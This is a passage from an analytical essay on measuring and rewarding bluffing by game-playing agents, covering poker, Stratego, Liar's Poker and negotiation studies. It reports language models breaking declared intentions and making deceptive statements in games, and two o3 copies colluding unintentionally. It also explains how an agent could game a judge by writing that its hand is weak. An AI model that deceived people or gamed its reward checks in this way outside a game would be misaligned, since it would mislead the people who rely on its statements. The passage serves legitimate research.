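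An exact mechanical label can still measure the wrong thing. In another of Merrill and Srivastava's settings, a guide earns money for each instruction it gives to somebody in a maze, and the program labels any move off the shortest path as deceptive. They acknowledge that this rule doesn't distinguish an incompetent guide from a dishonest one.

A program may also have to wait to detect a lie. In the game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language models declare what they will do next turn, and the program then compares each declaration with the model's action. The models broke 44% of their declarations even without permission to lie, and 65% with permission. A designer could not reward these lies until a turn later, and could not use the comparison alone to distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

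Bluffs are even harder to detect in free conversation. In Werewolf, players with secret roles argue about who the werewolves are, and no simple comparison can check everything they might say. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a Werewolf test in which werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of turns, judged by the speakers' own reports of whether they were being honest. The paper calls these self-reports a weaker standard than logged facts. They would be weaker still as the basis for a reward, since an agent could increase its reward by falsely reporting that it had lied.

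### Estimating strength in poker

A poker player who bets makes no claim about their hand, so the program needs a rule for how weak a hand must be for a bet to count as a bluff. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) defines a bluff as a bet or raise made in the hope of a fold, with a hand that is probably weaker than the hands an opponent would call with. To apply this definition, a program would need to know which hands the opponent would call with and whether the bettor hopes for a fold.

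Programs usually approximate a hand's strength by its *equity*, the probability that it will win if the players compare cards at the end (the *showdown*). They estimate equity by dealing the unseen cards at random many times and counting the wins. Researchers have used this Monte Carlo method to label bluffs while training agents to play Texas Hold'em.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven language models play 1,000 hands of Texas Hold'em. It counts a bet or raise as a bluff attempt if the first three shared cards are on the table and the player's equity is below 35%. This cutoff is awkward with several players because, if the equity estimate covers everyone still in the hand, an average hand against two opponents has an equity of 33% and counts as weak.

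A player may also bet a weak hand by mistake. Singla and colleagues therefore show the player's written reasoning to another language model, which judges whether the player knew the hand was weak. This rules out bets by players who misread their cards. It doesn't quite establish an intention to bluff, and it doesn't work for agents that don't write down their reasoning.

Singla and colleagues' worked example is Grok 4, which made six bluff attempts. The judge considered all six deliberate, and four made every opponent fold, for a success rate of 67%. With so few attempts, one more success would have raised the rate to 83%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 50%. They mark any score based on fewer than 20 attempts as low-confidence.

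### Bluffing in Leduc Hold'em

The most detailed attempt to detect bluffs made by agents that learned from play alone is a study of Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game usually played with six cards. Each player gets one private card before a first round of betting. The dealer then turns up one public card, and a second round follows. A private card that matches the public card makes a pair, which beats any unpaired card. Otherwise the higher private card wins.

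*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) extends the game to a full 52-card deck and uses suits to break ties. One player starts with 1 chip in the pot and the other with 2. Raises are 2 chips before the public card and 4 chips after it, and each player can raise at most twice per round.

Two agents trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 that were recorded for analysis. One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The other used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Neither received any reward for bluffing. The CFR agent won 50% to 54% of the games during most of training.

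This version of CFR learned by playing against the DQN rather than itself. The usual guarantee that CFR approaches an equilibrium requires both players to keep their regret low, which a DQN isn't guaranteed to do. The researchers also say that they trained too briefly to be sure of equilibrium play. For both reasons, the CFR agent is not a reliable standard for how much a good player should bluff.

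**The threshold detector.** The simpler of their two detectors gives each hand a score:

score = 4 × rank + suit, plus 1,000 for a pair

A raise with a score of 32 or less counts as an attempted bluff. Začiragić and colleagues say this means an unpaired card below ten, which fits the formula if twos have rank 0 and the suits run from 1 to 4. The bluff succeeds if the opponent folds at once.

The cutoff is generous, because ranks below ten make up 32 of the 52 cards, or about 62%. An agent that raised without looking at its card would appear to be bluffing in 62% of its raises before the public card is dealt. The cutoff also includes six cards from the top half of the deck, the four nines and the two higher eights. On high card alone, a nine beats a random opposing card about 58% of the time, so a player who raises with a nine may be making a *value bet*, a bet with a hand they expect to be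 best.

The results suggest that this happened a lot. The CFR agent's labelled bluffs became more frequent as its card improved from a two to a nine, the highest card the cutoff allowed. Začiragić and colleagues think that CFR was choosing weak hands with some chance of winning, as human players do. A simpler explanation is that it raised more often with better cards, and the cutoff split an ordinary betting pattern in two. This explanation would be right if its raises kept increasing with tens, Jacks and Queens. The DQN's labelled bluffs were most common with threes to sixes, and bets with those cards are hard to mistake for value bets.

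**The statistical detector.** The other detector starts from a formal definition. A player with hand *h* bluffs with a move *a* if the move passes two tests:

- Misrepresentation: s(h) < the average of s(h′), where *s* is the strength of a hand and *h′* ranges over the hands an observer would expect after seeing the move.
- Profit: u(h, a) > u(h, passive), where *u* is the expected payoff and the passive move is a check or a call.

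A move counts as a bluff if the player's hand is weaker than observers would infer and the move earns more than playing passively would. The second condition is meant to exclude pointless aggression.

But the definition misses some real bluffs. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player bets every King and a third of the Jacks. With the cards numbered 1 to 3, an opponent holding the Queen expects a bettor's average strength to be ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. Betting the Jack, which has a strength of 1, therefore passes the misrepresentation test. It fails the profit test, however, because betting and checking the Jack both lose one chip on average at equilibrium. Changing "more than" to "at least as much as" in the profit test would fix this.

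The definition also counts some honest bets as bluffs, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose a player in von Neumann and Morgenstern's model never bluffs and bets only with hands above 7/9, while the opponent calls with hands above 5/9. An observer who knows the player's habits expects an average strength of 8/9 after a bet, so every bet with a hand between 7/9 and 8/9 passes the misrepresentation test. These bets, which make up half of the player's bets, also pass the profit test, so the definition counts them as bluffs. For example, a hand of 0.8 earns about 0.69 chips if the player bets and 0.60 if the player checks.

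Working out an observer's full beliefs took too much computing, so the researchers' code uses a shortcut. It groups the hands that were played with the same move in the same situation and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their strengths. It counts a hand as misrepresented if its strength is more than half a standard deviation below the mean. The code treats pairs and unpaired cards separately, and if pairs make up more than 70% of the raises in a situation, it counts every raise with unpaired cards as misrepresentation. For the profit test, it uses payoffs instead of expected payoffs.

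The shortcut brings its own errors:

- Some hands will nearly always be well below the average. If the strengths are evenly spread, about 36% of them fall below the line, whatever the agent is doing.
- The code can label a raise with a pair as a bluff. With only one public card, a pair can lose only to another pair of the same rank in a higher suit, and a random opponent has a card of that rank just 4% of the time. Raising with a pair is about as far from bluffing as the game allows.
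- If "payoffs" means the result of the single hand, a bluff that the opponent called and beat could fail the profit test. Failed bluffs would then drop out of the count, and the success rate would look better than it was.

### What the Leduc results support

CFR attempted more bluffs than the DQN according to both detectors, and the statistical detector found fewer bluffs overall. The success rates were close:

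| Agent | Success rate, threshold detector | Success rate, statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

Začiragić and colleagues conclude that both agents bluff and that bluffing comes from the game more than from the algorithm. The first conclusion looks right, because CFR sometimes raised with twos and the DQN often raised with threes and fours, which are all weak cards. Some of these raises may have been mistakes by agents that were still learning, but the agents did raise with weak cards without a specific reward for doing so.

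The finding that CFR bluffs more is less certain. Two months earlier, *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (Začiragić, 2025) compared the same two algorithms in the six-card game and found that the DQN bluffed much more than CFR. Its detector counted any raise with an unpaired Jack or Queen as a bluff, which covers four of the six cards, and its agents trained for only 10,000 games. The two studies used different decks, training and cutoffs, so it is impossible to tell which difference reversed the result. The earlier paper's counts are also inconsistent, with roughly 44,000 bluffs by the DQN but only about 19,000 recorded responses to them.

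Each agent's success rate is the rate at which its opponent folds when the agent raises with low cards. The similar rates for CFR and the DQN show that each folded to the other's bluffs about equally often, which doesn't mean they are equally good at bluffing.

Nor does a rate of 36% tell us whether the bluffs made money. If a bluff always loses when called, it breaks even against giving up when

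success rate = bet ÷ (pot + bet).

After the public card in Leduc, a 4-chip bluff into a pot of 4 has to work half the time to break even, while the same bluff into a pot of 8 has to work only a third of the time. A 36% success rate would lose money in the smaller pot and make a slight profit in the larger one. In Kuhn poker, where the bet is 1 chip and the pot is 2, the first player's equilibrium bluff with the Jack works exactly one time in three.

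### What counts as a success

The easiest test of a bluff's success is whether the opponent folds immediately, but this test misses bluffs that take longer to work. In the six-card study, neither agent folded to a bluff before the public card appeared, so every early bluff failed the test, even if it helped persuade the opponent to fold later. Suppose an agent raises with a three and the opponent calls. The public card is a King, the agent bets again, and the opponent folds. The program records one failure and one success, although the opponent may have folded because of both the raise and the later bet.

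In the card game Cheat, the obvious equivalent of a successful bluff is a false claim that nobody challenges. But players may let a claim go even when they suspect it is false, because a wrong challenge is penalized. One of Philip's agents is designed to challenge opponents who have fewer than three cards left. If this agent lets a lie pass early in the game, that may be because the liar still had a lot of cards.

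A program could instead count a bluff as successful whenever the bluffer wins the hand. This rule includes bluffs that make the opponent fold later, but it also rewards luck. An agent that raises with a two in Leduc has about a 6% chance of pairing it with the public card. If the opponent calls the raise and the public card is then a two, the agent will probably win even though the bluff failed.

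A changed belief is the hardest success to measure. *MafiaScope* (2026) measures beliefs in language models playing Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. The program asks the players about each other's roles and checks their answers against the true roles, without adding the questions or answers to the history that the players act on. Some players were confident but wrong, and some voted in ways that didn't match what they had just reported. A bluff can therefore change a player's beliefs without changing the player's actions. A poker agent such as a DQN can't answer questions, so a reward for changing its beliefs has to rely on an estimate of them.

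### Folds that would have happened anyway

Some opponents would have folded whether or not the agent bluffed. Counting these folds as successes makes a bluff look more effective than it was.

Suppose an agent raises with weak cards in the first round of 100 hands, and the opponent folds before the showdown in 40 of them. To measure how many folds the raises added, the program replays the hands from the same positions, with the agent calling instead. The agent still bets in some second rounds, and the opponent folds in 25 hands. The raises therefore added 15 folds, so the bluffs' success rate is 15% rather than 40%.

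Comparing raises and calls in the game records takes less computation but can mislead. Suppose the records also contain 100 hands where the agent had equally weak cards and called, and the opponent folded in 10 of them. The raises seem to have caused 30 folds. This overstates their effect because the agent chose when to raise. It may have raised mainly when the opponent's earlier play looked weak, and many of those opponents would have folded later anyway.

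| What the program compares the 100 raises with | Folds it credits to the raises | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40% |
| Other hands in which the agent chose to call | 30 | 30% |
| The same hands, replayed with a call | 15 | 15% |

Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a patient would have fallen ill without being exposed to a chemical. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both did happen. For a fold after a raise, it is

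(fold rate after a raise − fold rate after a call) ÷ fold rate after a raise.

With the replayed hands, this gives (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.40, or 37.5%. In other words, 15 of the 40 folds needed the raise.

The formula assumes that nothing else influences both the agent's choice and the opponent's fold, which is why the program should replay the same hands. It also assumes that a raise never prevents a fold. That is doubtful in poker, because a raise makes the pot bigger and gives the opponent a better reason to call later. If the raises kept 5 opponents in the hand who would otherwise have folded, they must have caused 20 of the 40 folds. Tian and Pearl show that without the second assumption, the formula gives only a minimum for the number of folds the raises caused. For a designer who wants to reward extra folds, the net gain is still 15.

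The measured success rate also depends on which alternative action the bluff is compared with. In Kuhn poker, an opponent can't fold after the first player checks, because the rules don't let the first player bet after checking. So if the first player's bluff is compared with a check, every fold to it counts as caused by the bluff, and the success rate stays at one third.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) builds a comparison of this kind into a reward. The program calculates how likely another agent is to take each action after what the first agent did. It compares this with the average over the other actions the first agent could have taken, and gives the first agent a larger reward for a bigger difference. In two games about sharing resources, groups with this reward collected more in total. One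 agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could use its movements to find food they couldn't see.

The same reward would be a poor success bonus for bluffing, because any change in the opponent's behaviour earns it. A raise that makes the opponent much more likely to call would earn a large reward, even though it is a bad bluff. A designer could fix this by rewarding only an increase in the probability of a fold. To calculate that increase, the program would need the opponent's policy or a model that predicts the opponent's actions. Jaques and colleagues also trained such a model.

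### What detection errors would teach an agent

If the detector is faulty, the agent learns to do whatever gets labelled a successful bluff, even when it isn't one. For example, if a program uses the threshold rule from the Leduc study and rewards every labelled bluff that wins the hand, the best cards to "bluff" with are nines, because they win most often when the opponent calls. The agent could get the reward for ordinary value bets and learn little about bluffing.

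A fixed cutoff can also distort the play of better cards. If raising earns a bonus with a nine but not with a ten, and the bonus is large enough, the agent may raise with nines and call with tens even when the game reward favours raising with both.

The statistical detector has an advantage here because its cutoff moves with the agent's play. If the agent started raising only with weak cards, the average strength of its raises would drop and most of the bonuses would disappear. To keep earning them, it would also have to raise with strong cards, which makes its bluffs believable. However, the detector would also reward the weakest honest raises of an agent that never bluffs.

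Using a language model to judge intentions creates another loophole. The judge in Singla and colleagues' study checks for signs that the player knew the hand was weak. An agent rewarded for the judge's verdict could learn to write that its hand is weak before every bet, without changing how it plays. Using their overall bluffing score as the reward would also partly reward calling more often with weak hands, which is usually a mistake.

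Both Leduc detectors examine only raises, so an agent that slow-plays a pair gets no reward for it. Rewarding only weak raises would teach the agent to bluff with weak hands but not to hide strong ones. A detector could catch slow play by reversing the misrepresentation test and flagging checks made with hands much stronger than an observer would expect.

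## Rewarding only the result of the game

A designer who wants an agent that wins can leave out every deception reward and train it on the game reward alone. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. A strategy that is best under the game reward already bluffs as often as bluffing pays.
2. The agent can learn such a strategy, or one close to it, from the game reward.

If both premises are true, the reward needs nothing beyond the result of the game. The first is true almost by definition, but the second is a claim about learning algorithms and can be false.

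The argument also assumes that winning is the goal. A designer who wants an entertaining opponent that bluffs a lot may not get one from the game reward, since the first player in Kuhn poker can play perfectly without ever bluffing.

### Why the best strategy already bluffs enough

The game reward counts every effect of a bluff on a player's results, including the pots won when opponents fold, the chips lost when they call, and the extra calls that strong hands get later because opponents have seen bluffs. If a strategy earns the most possible on average, bluffing more or less often cannot increase its earnings.

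The best strategy depends on the opponent, however. In Kuhn poker, the first player should always bluff with a Jack against an opponent who always folds the Queen, and never against one who always calls with it.

In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can aim for an equilibrium strategy whoever its opponent is, because any such strategy guarantees at least the value of the game. Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash towards an equilibrium for this reason, arguing that a strategy built for the worst case usually does well against people too.

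The guarantee does not hold with three players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails at the same moment, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 chip each. If all three always show heads, everyone breaks even and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Always showing tails is another. But a player who learned to show heads and then meets two players who learned to show tails pays 2 chips every round. Tossing a coin only reduces the loss to an average of 1 chip per round.

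Negotiations raise a different problem, because both sides gain from reaching a deal. It is an equilibrium for either side to insist on the best items while the other gives way, but two agents that have both learned to insist will get nothing. The first premise holds only in a weaker form in such games. The best strategy against particular partners bluffs as often as is useful against them, and it may do badly against others.

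### A bluff in Lerpa

In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained agents to play Lerpa, a card game for four players, with chips won or lost as the only reward. Each player gets three cards and either folds, losing no chips, or stays in to play them over three rounds called tricks. The highest card wins each trick, and cards of one suit, the trumps, beat all the others. A player earns 1 chip for each trick won, but loses 3 for staying in and winning none.

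Each agent used a small neural network to predict how many chips a hand would bring, given its own cards and which players had stayed in. It usually chose the action with the highest prediction and occasionally tried another. After each decision, it adjusted its prediction towards the next one. At the end of the hand, it adjusted its prediction towards the actual result. This method is called temporal-difference learning.

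The evidence for bluffing comes from a single deal that four agents played repeatedly. The first player stayed in with one low trump and two other low cards. The third player folded a better hand that included a high trump and an ace. The fourth player, who had two high trumps, won all three tricks. When the first player eventually began to fold, the third player immediately began to stay in. Hurwitz and Marwala conclude that the first player's bluff had been making the third player fold.

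The weak hand drove out a better one, but it is doubtful that the first player had learned to bluff. Staying in lost 3 chips each time, and the agent stopped doing so. The cards also never changed, so the third player may have learned only that its hand did badly against two opponents and better against one, without inferring anything about the first player's cards. The Leduc agents, which raised with weak cards over many thousands of different deals, are better evidence that bluffing can develop without a deception reward.

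### Stratego from wins and losses

A Stratego game can last hundreds of moves, and the game reward comes only at the end. DeepNash began with random play and improved by playing itself. Perolat and colleagues did change the reward during training, but the change had nothing to do with bluffing. It penalized each player for moving away from a reference policy:

adjusted reward = game reward − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b))

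Here π(a) is the probability of the agent's action *a* under its policy, and π_ref(a) is the probability of that action under the reference policy. The last term is the same quantity for the opponent's action *b*, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty stops the agent and its copy from cycling between strategies. Training under the adjusted reward settles on a stable pair of policies. These become the new reference policies, and the process repeats. Once a policy matches its reference, both logarithms are zero, so the process ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

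Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to play heads half the time. They start with reference policies that play heads 99.9% of the time. The first round of training settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other, and further rounds approach 50% for both. In Stratego, a neural network can only approximate the result, but this process produced the bluffs with Scouts and the hidden 10.

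DeepNash's record of 42 wins in 50 ranked matches overstated its strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most players had left the website by the time of the test. The remaining opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

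Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, even though he knew it would not adapt to him. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

Ataraxos also learned by self-play, becoming more likely to repeat decisions that led to wins. A second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, which helps the program search ahead during a game. A designer could use such a network to reward an agent for misleading its opponent, but Sokota and colleagues did not.

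Players reported, from impressions rather than counts, that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do and uses others that people consider far too risky. If they are right, a bonus for bluffing like a human expert would probably have made the agent worse. The same methods also worked in Barrage Stratego, a version with 8 pieces a side where playing well takes more bluffing and more hiding of strength. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game Barrage matches against three of the top four players in the world.

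### Poker and Liar's Poker

The strongest poker programs also worked out their strategies by self-play, with chips as the reward. In 2017 one of them, Libratus, finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead of a group of professionals in two-player games, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Frank Pfenning, who headed the university's computer science department, said that a computer "can't win at poker if it can't bluff". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Libratus made aggressive "overbets", or bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time. Overbets aren't always bluffs, but they are another example of the game reward producing a style that experts would not have thought to reward.

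Pluribus, a program from 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker. Noam Brown, one of its developers, explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that the program bluffs because opponents would know to fold if it bet only good hands. Facebook, where Brown worked, said in its announcement that constant bluffing would be too predictable and would probably lose a lot of money. Bluffing too little and bluffing too much both cost chips, so a reward based only on the game's result already penalizes both.

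This success was not guaranteed in theory, because an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to avoid losing on average against five opponents. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that games with several players raise fundamental issues that two-player games don't. The case for relying on the game reward in multiplayer poker therefore rests on experimental results.

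In six-player poker most players fold early, which often leaves only two in the hand, while Liar's Poker keeps everyone involved. Each player holds some secret digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If all the other players challenge, the bidder can let the bid stand or make one higher bid, called a rebid. A correct final bid wins 1 unit from each opponent, and a wrong one loses 1 unit to each. A player can bluff by bidding on a digit they don't hold, but this isn't a lie because a bid is a guess about the total.

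Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used DeepNash's learning method to train an agent called Solly on small versions of this game. They tested it against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, over 100 hands of each version:

| Version | Hands Solly won | Average winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | 48% | −4 | 10 |
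| Two players, five digits each | 55% | 10 | 10 |
| Three players, three digits each | 54% | 17 | 15 |

With so few hands, all three results are consistent with Solly and the humans being equally good.

In the three-player game, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Experienced players had long thought that rebidding as often as Solly did was a mistake. Dewey and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that Solly bluffed more, but some of the extra rebids may not have been bluffs, because a player with a strong hand also has reason to rebid.

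It is also not certain that 33% is the right rate. New agents trained specifically to beat Solly in the three-player game won about 0.25 units per hand. That is much less than the 1 unit they won against an early version, but it means Solly was still some way from unbeatable.

An agent's results also depend on who else is playing. Solly had beaten a single copy of OpenAI's o3 language model in the two-player game, but in another test it played against two copies and lost 3 points per 100 hands, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Both copies bid according to their own hands and assumed that others did the same, so each gave the other accurate information. Dewey and colleagues describe this as a subtle form of collusion, although neither copy had planned it.

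### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found deception in a game where both players can gain from an agreement. Two negotiators divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The items are worth 10 points in total to each negotiator, but neither can see how the other values each item. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

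The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then trained it further against a fixed copy of the imitation model, rewarding it only for the points it earned from the deal. Their strongest negotiator also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message.

In one negotiation, only the two hats had value to this agent. It first asked for everything except the ball, then offered to give up the books in return for the hats. The human accepted, and the agent scored 10 out of 10. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases in which an agent feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could later "compromise". The opening demand is a bluff in the sense used here, because the agent made no explicit claim about what the books were worth to it.

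The agents got no reward for deception, but they had learned from human negotiations, so some of their feigned interest could be imitation. Lewis and colleagues think the people in their data were generally honest, which would make planning and the points reward the more likely cause. They don't report how often the agents feigned interest before and after the reward training, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

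The results against people also show where the outcome-only argument can go wrong:

| Agent | Points against the imitator | Points against people | Deals agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 77% |
| Points reward and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |

The hard bargainer did far better than the imitator against its practice partner, but no better against people, because people often preferred no deal to giving in. The points correctly measured what the designers wanted, but the practice partner gave in more easily than people do. Adding a deception reward would not have fixed this and might well have made it worse.

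### When the agent never finds the bluff

The best argument for a deception reward is that the agent may not discover useful bluffs without one. Bluffing works only within a larger strategy, and an agent that has learned part of that strategy can do worse than one that has learned none of it.

Suppose that the first player in Kuhn poker checks every hand, which is one of the equilibrium strategies, and then starts to bet some cards. The second player notices which cards these are and responds as well as possible with the Queen, while otherwise playing the equilibrium strategy. The table gives the average result of each card:

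| What the first player bets | What the second player does with the Queen | Result with the Jack | Result with the King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Faces no bets | −1 | 7/6 |
| Some Jacks | Calls | −2 when bet | 7/6 |
| Some Kings | Folds | −1 | 1 when bet |
| Both, with fewer than three Kings per Jack | Calls | −2 when bet | 3/2 when bet |
| Both, with more than three Kings per Jack | Folds | −1/2 when bet | 1 when bet |

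Betting only Jacks loses an extra chip each time, because the second player learns that every bet is a bluff. Betting only Kings loses a sixth of a chip each time, because the second player learns to fold. An agent that tries either change alone will learn to undo it. The gains and losses cancel only when it bets about three Kings for every Jack. With slightly more Kings than that, each Jack gains half a chip compared with checking, and three Kings lose a sixth of a chip each, or half a chip in total. Sokota and colleagues describe it as a general feature of hidden information that how often a player makes one decision changes what the player's other decisions are worth.

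The Kuhn player loses nothing by giving up, but in von Neumann and Morgenstern's game, a first player who never bets only breaks even, forgoing the 1/9 of a chip per hand that equilibrium play wins.

But there is also an easier way to learn to bluff in that game. If opponents call too often, betting strong hands is immediately profitable. The opponents then learn to fold more, which makes bluffing profitable. Each step improves the results of the player who takes it, which is probably one reason why agents so often learn to bluff through self-play. They are more likely to fail when strong hands gain little from betting, or when the agent has stopped betting altogether.

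Hurwitz and Marwala saw an extreme case in which an agent stopped playing hands altogether. Their first Lerpa agent faced three opponents who always stayed in and chose cards at random. It lost chips early on and began to fold every hand. After about 40 hands it played a few more, lost again, and then folded every hand from then on. Folding always earns zero, so it gave the agent no information about which hands were worth playing. Making the agent try more random actions left it playing too much like its opponents. When it was forced to play its first 200 hands, it learned to beat its opponents consistently.

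Long games make discovery even harder. Suppose a feint takes five particular moves in a row, and an untrained agent makes each of them one time in ten. It will complete the feint about once in 100,000 attempts, and the win or loss at the end of the game will give little indication of which moves helped. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, enough for such a rare sequence to come up by chance, but a designer with a small budget may not be able to run enough games for this to happen.

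*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, a war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. At first it couldn't learn on the full map because randomly moving players almost never captured the enemy base. The researchers therefore started the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance as the agent improved. They also added an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping its choices varied.

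With this help, the agent reached first place on the game's public ranking and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever. Feints are a normal part of Generals.io, but Straka and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent used them, so its wins are only indirect evidence about deception.

They also tested how much extra rewards during the game would have helped. After 24 hours of training, agents with these rewards led by 150 Elo points, which means winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63% of games. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play, and the researchers expect the advantage to keep shrinking. Two of the researchers had earlier built an agent with less computing power. Without the extra rewards, that agent became too aggressive and easy to exploit, and it lost 72% of its games to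 a version that had them.

Weak opponents can also teach an agent the wrong bluffs. In longer versions of Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues found that self-play often rewarded absurdly high bids, because the other player would bid even higher and lose. Training can also suffer when an agent's play loses variety too soon. When Sokota and colleagues too quickly reduced the penalty that kept Ataraxos's play varied, the program improved fast at first, then lost much of its ability to learn and often became easy to exploit.

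Starting positions, forced play and entropy bonuses make an agent try more things without specifying what it should find. A deception reward is more direct because it rewards the agent for continuing to bluff while bluffs still lose. But none of these studies identifies a useful bluff that an agent missed and a deception reward would have taught it. The Lerpa agent failed to play at all, and the first Generals.io agents failed to capture a base.

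The bonus might also have to be large. The Kuhn player who has begun to bet Jacks but not Kings loses one more chip by bluffing than by checking, so the bonus would have to be worth at least one chip, as much as the ante, to keep the agent bluffing.

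## What a small payment for bluffing does to play

In Kuhn poker, a bonus far smaller than the ante can change the play of an agent that already plays well, because at equilibrium, betting a Jack earns the same on average as checking it. The game is small enough to work out the effect exactly. The calculations below start from Kuhn's rules and don't come from a published study.

### The two bonuses as formulas

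An attempt bonus of *a* chips and a success bonus of *s* chips change the agent's reward for a hand as follows:

- Attempt bonus: reward = chips won + *a* × (1 if the agent made a labelled bluff, otherwise 0)
- Success bonus: reward = chips won + *s* × (1 if the agent made a labelled bluff and the opponent folded, otherwise 0)

To keep detection errors out of the calculation, suppose the bluff detector labels every opening bet the first player makes with a Jack, and no other move. Only the first player gets the bonus, so the second player plays for chips alone.

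### An opponent who never adjusts

Let *c* again be the probability that the second player calls a bet with the Queen. Checking the Jack loses 1 chip. Betting it loses 2 to a King and averages 1 − 3*c* against a Queen, which is equally likely, so the gain from betting rather than checking is

½(−2) + ½(1 − 3c) − (−1) = (1 − 3c)/2.

If the opponent calls 40% of the time, a bluff loses 0.1 chips more than a check on average, since (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1. An agent trained on chips alone therefore learns never to bluff against this opponent.

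The opponent folds only with the Queen, so a bluff succeeds with probability (1 − c)/2. Adding the success bonus makes the gain from bluffing

(1 − 3c)/2 + s(1 − c)/2,

which is positive when

s > (3c − 1)/(1 − c).

This threshold applies when *c* is at least 1/3. When *c* = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3 of a chip. A success bonus of 0.34 adds an average of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 chips per bluff, slightly more than the 0.1 that the bluff loses, so the agent switches from never bluffing to always bluffing. It gets a Jack in a third of its hands, so it loses about 33 more chips over 1,000 hands.

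An attempt bonus arrives whatever the opponent does, so it only has to exceed the loss itself, (3c − 1)/2:

| How often the opponent calls with the Queen | Attempt bonus needed, equal to the chips lost per bluff | Success bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 7 |
| 100% | 1 | No amount is enough |

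One advantage of the success bonus over the attempt bonus is that it shrinks as bluffs succeed less often. It is zero against an opponent who always calls.

If the opponent calls less than a third of the time, bluffing every Jack is already the best play, and neither bonus changes that. So against a fixed opponent, a bonus can't improve an agent that already plays as well as possible for chips. It could still help one that has wrongly learned not to bluff. Simulations by Guazzini and Vilone offer some indirect support for this. In their simplest game, two players each hold one of 25 cards and decide at the same moment whether to call or fold. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how they learn. At high values, a win raises the probability of calling with that card a lot, and a loss lowers it only a little. A player with this setting at 0.5 bluffed more than an opponent at 0.3, and won. Weighting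 wins more heavily than losses is a bit like receiving a bonus for the wins. But the opponent had learned to fold too often, so the result isn't evidence for extra bluffing against an opponent who calls at the right rate.

### Why such small amounts matter

The agent's average reward with a Jack is −1 plus the bluffing rate times the gain from bluffing. Unless that gain is zero, the best bluffing rate is therefore 0 or 1. A bonus that is small compared with the pot can still change the agent's choice if it is larger than the difference in average reward between the two moves.

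At equilibrium, that difference is zero wherever a player mixes between actions. Against an opponent who calls with the Queen one time in three, bluffing and checking have the same expected value in chips, so a bonus of a thousandth of a chip makes "always bluff" the best strategy. The agent loses no chips on average by doing this until the opponent notices and starts to call more often.

Other choices are much less sensitive. Against the same opponent, opening with a bet on the Queen loses 1/2 of a chip on average and checking loses 1/3, so a bonus for betting the Queen would not change play until it reached 1/6 of a chip. Calling with the Jack loses one chip more than folding. Small bonuses therefore affect exactly the decisions where good play depends on choosing each action with the right probability.

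A learning agent also detects the attempt bonus sooner than the average loss from bluffing, because the bonus is the same amount every time. A single bluff wins 1 chip or loses 2, so the agent needs about 750 bluffs to estimate the average result with a standard error of 0.05 chips. Before then, an average loss of 0.1 chips per bluff is hard to detect.

### An opponent who adapts

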